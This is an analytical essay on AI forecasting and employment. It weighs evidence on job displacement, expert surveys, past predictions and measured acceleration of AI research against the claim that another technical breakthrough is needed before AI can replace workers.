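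In April 2026 Cotra thought AI had probably not yet reached adequacy at AI research. If teams of agents replaced all the researchers, she expected them to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. She expected it within a couple of years and thought parity might take another couple. Adequacy is hard to observe, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could only just manage it.

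Long-horizon planning is clearly necessary for these milestones, because with no people left, the AI itself has to notice when six months of work is heading the wrong way. But farming also shows that the milestones are a poor guide to job losses. It employs a far smaller share of workers in rich countries than it did two centuries ago, even though its machines have never come close to adequacy. If AI affected office work in the same way, most of the jobs could go while a few people continued to do all the long-term planning.

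Narayanan doubts that anything an AI company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He argues that even AI that improves itself would not automatically become humanlike or superintelligent, or transform the economy, because each of these has its own obstacles. A new medicine still needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. Companies have to connect AI to their existing systems, professions have to make their unwritten knowledge available to it, and lawmakers have to change rules that forbid its use. He expects this to take decades.

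He also distinguishes reliability from ability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks may do the same 70% correctly every time, so a company can give it only those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. His team measured reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

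Narayanan also cites what happened to radiologists and translators. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, although AI could translate almost as well as people nearly ten years ago. In both cases, cheaper work seems to have led people to want more of it. Narayanan and his co-author also examined companies that blamed AI for layoffs, and he reports that all of them were under financial pressure.

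The case against sudden, universal replacement is convincing, but it is weaker against replacement within several years. Some of the obstacles he lists are weaknesses of present AI. A system that was reliable and learned unwritten knowledge on the job, as a new employee does, would remove two of them, though the clinical trials and the laws would remain. His examples also all come from a time when AI could do only part of the work. Radiologists benefited from faster scan reading because somebody still had to do the rest of the job, and they would not benefit in the same way from a system that did all of it.

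If Narayanan is right, people who argue that a breakthrough is missing give planning too much importance. Better planning would not be enough to replace workers quickly. It also would not be necessary for economic change, since he thinks AI will transform the economy over the next couple of decades even if models stop improving.

### Redesigning the work

Employers could redesign jobs so that AI never has to plan for months. Factories went through a similar change with electricity. They gained little when their owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after the owners rearranged the building and gave each machine its own motor.

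Suppose a company has five account managers. Each spends 32 hours a week on quotes, reports and routine replies, and eight hours deciding what to do for clients over the coming year. If agents can do the routine work as a series of short tasks, the planning that remains takes 40 hours a week, or one full-time job. The company then needs one manager instead of five, even though no agent could do a manager's whole job. In practice it might keep two or three, because somebody has to check the agents' work, and because a manager who no longer writes the reports may know too little about the clients to plan well.

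Some jobs need no redesign before AI can take them over. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* points out that many call centre employees log on, answer one call or chat after another, and rarely take part in anything else. A person costs $2 to $10 a call, and the post predicts that AI will cost pennies. Each call is a short task, so replacing these workers requires hardly any long-horizon planning. If AI's poor planning were the main thing protecting jobs, call centre jobs should be disappearing fast.

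Call centre jobs are disappearing, but slowly. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office and administrative employment. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing. This comparison makes a general economic slowdown a less likely cause, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes particular to call centres, such as better websites.

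The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, shows the opposite trend. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports industry association figures showing that employment there rose by about 4% in 2025, or roughly 60,000 workers, to 1.68 million. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes growth overseas. The two trends are compatible if companies are moving calls from expensive countries to cheap ones while the total falls. The association's count also includes other outsourced business work, and it has an interest in reporting good news.

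Neither total shows how many people the industry would employ without AI. According to The Straits Times, a 2025 study found that AI assistance let support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, companies would need 13% fewer staff, but lower prices might bring in more work. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the country's outsourcing revenue is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if each worker were getting more done.

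### Young workers

Employers who redesign work around AI can often avoid layoffs by hiring fewer beginners. The most informative study of whether this is happening is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, employment in the highly exposed group fell by 16% relative to the other group.

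The researchers have since extended the data to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They report that employment of young people in the exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

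The details fit replacement by redesign fairly well. Employment fell among young people in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced people in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The declines occurred mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work. A company can give an agent the defined tasks it used to give a junior employee and leave the planning to a senior one.

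But the study can't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked. However, it shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before AI was widely used, and the gaps in ADP's data are larger than those in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a crisis in one such survey. They examined US graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, when most new graduates look for work. Unemployment had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to find a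 programming job and takes one in a shop isn't unemployed.

French data are similarly mixed. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

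AI's effect on employment across the US economy is still too small to see clearly. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 that asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Of those businesses, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The survey predates the strongest current models, and a manager who decided not to advertise a junior post because of AI might well have answered "no change".

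Hiring fewer beginners also creates a problem that takes years to appear. Junior staff prepare for larger responsibilities by doing simpler tasks, and Punongbayan warns that an industry that automates those tasks may produce fewer experienced workers while still needing them. He recommends paid apprenticeships. Without them, companies will need AI that can do senior employees' planning by the time those employees retire.

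## The case for and against needing another breakthrough

Whether AI will be ready to replace senior staff when they retire depends partly on whether scaling up current methods will produce models that can plan over long periods. Many well-known researchers doubt that it will, but they disagree about what is missing.

### What the doubters think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is generalisation. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, and said that another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, said the field was returning to research, and guessed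 that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that his company had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and might be close to showing a first product. If the headline is right, his new approach still uses a language model.

Sutton objected on the same podcast in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people write and have no goal in the world that would show whether they were right. Reinforcement learning gives a model goals, but only during training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. An agent that writes and runs a program already does this to some extent, so engineering may have provided part of what he wants.

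Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is a less clear case. In October 2025 he predicted a decade of agents instead of a year of agents, because agents couldn't remember what people told them and were poor at using computers. But he considered these problems solvable, and predicting ten years of hard work doesn't imply that a new idea is needed. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had hardly worked before December but now basically did.

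LeCun would add a world model to this list, and Kambhampati would add an outside checker. All of these researchers could be right, in which case several breakthroughs are missing. But they expect the same failure for different reasons, which makes their case weaker than if they had all found the same obstacle.

Hassabis has kept shortening his forecast. The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three. The abilities he says AI lacks have changed too. In June, according to Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he said that a long context window wasn't enough and that agents also needed to consolidate and retain memories. By December he was stressing consistency and originality. According to Huxiu, he said that systems do well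 on some very hard tasks but fail basic ones, and that posing a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI had helped produce a machine-checked proof of that hypothesis the month before.

Originality hardly matters for most jobs. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* mentions Hassabis's test for it, the "Einstein Test", which a system would pass if it knew only the physics of 1911 and arrived at general relativity. Consistency matters a great deal, because a payroll clerk who solves difficult tax cases but adds up the hours wrong is a liability. Consistency is also where progress has been slow, if Narayanan's measurements of reliability are right.

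### What 475 researchers were asked

The most quoted evidence that experts doubt the current approach is a survey in the March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey had 475 respondents. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

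That is a large majority, but the question was about AGI, not jobs. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were about six months old when the report came out, so someone who expected them to reach AGI could have answered "unlikely" if they thought of those models as new. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, who see less of the newest systems than company researchers do but also have less reason to promote them.

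Forecasts in an older survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so researchers' answers about AGI are a poor guide to what they would say about jobs.

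### The case that the present method is enough

Amodei has argued since 2017 that computing power, plenty of varied data, enough training time, and an objective that keeps working at larger scales matter far more than clever techniques. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was improving steadily with scale, as pretraining had. He was about 90% sure that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch was that it would take one to three. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood.

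OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since published data on this. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness the result. He measures progress by log-perplexity, the average surprise at each token of text the model hasn't seen:

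L = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A lower L means better prediction. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If L is measured per token, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens (e^0.91). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

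In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate with a colleague that L fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still works. That seems right, and it counts against the view that the method had stopped producing improvements. But nobody knows which abilities will appear at which value of L. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

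Other people simply extrapolate from trends. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that METR's time horizon was growing about tenfold a year and gave a median estimate of three years until AGI. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. By November the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

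The growth in the length of tasks that models can complete doesn't rule out the need for another breakthrough, because past breakthroughs contributed to it. Growth might have been much slower if nobody had developed reasoning models. Extending the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding new ideas when they are needed, which is compatible with the doubters' view that replacing human workers needs another breakthrough.

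### Whether reasoning models were the breakthrough

In 2023 it was reasonable to claim that language models needed a new idea before they could plan. Reasoning models arrived a year later and did far better on planning tests. Whether the claim was right depends on whether reasoning models count as a new idea.

The size of the improvement from reasoning models suggests that they were a breakthrough. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that pretraining at OpenAI hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training and the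 shift to reasoning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and had long been sceptical of language models, called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" in December 2024.

Reasoning models were built from existing methods, though. Reinforcement learning was decades old, researchers had been prompting models to write out their steps since 2022, and the underlying transformer didn't change. Reasoning models probably don't count as a breakthrough if that means a new principle of learning, but they do if it means any change that more pretraining would not have produced.

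On the broader definition, the premise was true in 2023, but the breakthrough took about a year and came from a company already working on language models. Anyone who had accepted the premise and concluded that the breakthrough would take decades would have been badly wrong about the timing. On the narrower definition, the premise was false, because known methods were enough. Neither reading gives much reason to think that a missing idea will delay the replacement of workers for long, although one quick breakthrough can't show how long the next will take.

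The definition of "breakthrough" also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, if longer context windows and frequent retraining make continual learning work next year, optimists will call it scaling and some sceptics will call it the breakthrough they said was needed.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Both sides have made predictions definite enough to check:

| Who and when | Prediction | What followed |
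|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text, however large, will learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year |
| Marcus, May 2022 | By 2029, AI will fail at most of five tasks, including formalising mathematical proofs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Models now formalise research proofs, but robots still struggle with a blocked drawer |
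| Newport, 2024 | No amount of size or training will make a language model plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than a competition-winning planner |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year | False for the industry, though some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code by early 2026 |
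| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI will have an AI research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached the goal |

The sceptics in this table were wrong mostly about tests with clear answers, while the optimists were wrong mostly about how soon AI would change ordinary work, which is the issue in the argument about jobs. But six predictions are a small and selective sample, and sceptics also got general points right. For example, Marcus predicted before GPT-4 came out that it would still make things up and make foolish mistakes.

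Unlike the optimists, Hassabis underestimated progress. He told an audience in December that he had expected language to be much harder, because he thought a system would first need a deep understanding of abstract concepts. Patel says that two years ago he asked Amodei why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Models now do this routinely in mathematics.

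*AI 2027* is harder to judge because its authors have changed their minds twice. The scenario, published in April 2025, has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, though Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already a little later. In November 2025 he said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and put his estimate at around 2030. A year later he expected superintelligence in 2027 again, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

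METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic changed many forecasts. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.)

The scenario has therefore been more accurate about research than its critics expected, but it is too early to judge its predictions about the rest of the economy. A forecaster who moves a date by three years and then back again within about 18 months is responding honestly to evidence, but the date deserves little weight.

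### AI research as a source of the missing idea

If AI can do AI research, it may quickly find any idea that is still missing. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki thinks many rapid advances in pretraining, like those in mathematics, are conceivable as soon as 2027.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress with the company's version of a general capability index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current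 acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

Doubling the overall pace requires speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In growth rates, the two add up:

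growth in capability = growth in efficiency + growth in computing power

Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally grow at a rate of 1, so capability grows at 2. To double that to 4 without computing power growing any faster, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speed-up. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

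This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. It also starts from an uncertain doubling. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic's acceleration could also be the effect of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. After METR's study appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress had roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic only in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It argues that AI explains why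 the faster pace has continued, but its reasons are redacted.

OpenAI's falling loss has a similar alternative explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the loss broke from its trend. Solving that problem would have let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once. A later METR note, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes, reports that two general capability indices didn't break from their trends. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use extra written output. Until someone explains why the loss and the indices diverged, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI has found better ways to train AI.

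### Faster research and new concepts

Even a tenfold speed-up in AI development might only improve the present method. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make models dramatically different in nature. Good ideas would then be scarcer than good execution, and people would still have to supply the ideas.

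The controlled evidence so far comes from engineering. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. That is a large gain from changing the model, but someone had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Models did badly in METR's November test of designing evaluations, where they had to make those choices themselves.

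Patel, whose essay on continual learning had made him a leading sceptic, now thinks this matters less than it seems. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He accepts Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven open problems with a million-dollar reward each, without that ability.

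He thinks AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited value to them, but AI companies mainly want methods that work, so they need to test a long list of possible methods. He gives the example of the transformer, which a researcher he knows argues someone could have invented two years earlier, because many people had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to move information across long texts. Reasoning models also combined known parts.

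This argument is strong when progress on the missing idea can be measured. Researchers can measure how much an agent improves with experience, and they already have several candidate methods for updating its weights without destroying old skills. A long search through combinations of those methods might well find one that works. The argument is weaker for judgement, because nobody has a good score to guide the search. Newsroom America gives the choice of a research direction as an example.

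Forecasters who broadly agree about present models still differ over how much this will slow progress. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, puts it at about 20%, and his median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040.

Long tasks also take time to study. To find out whether a new kind of agent keeps getting better at one job for six months, researchers have to give it six months' worth of work. An agent works faster than a person, and a simulated employer can answer its emails at once, so the experiment might take only days. But if the agent has to learn how real clients react over a season, the experiment has to last the whole season.
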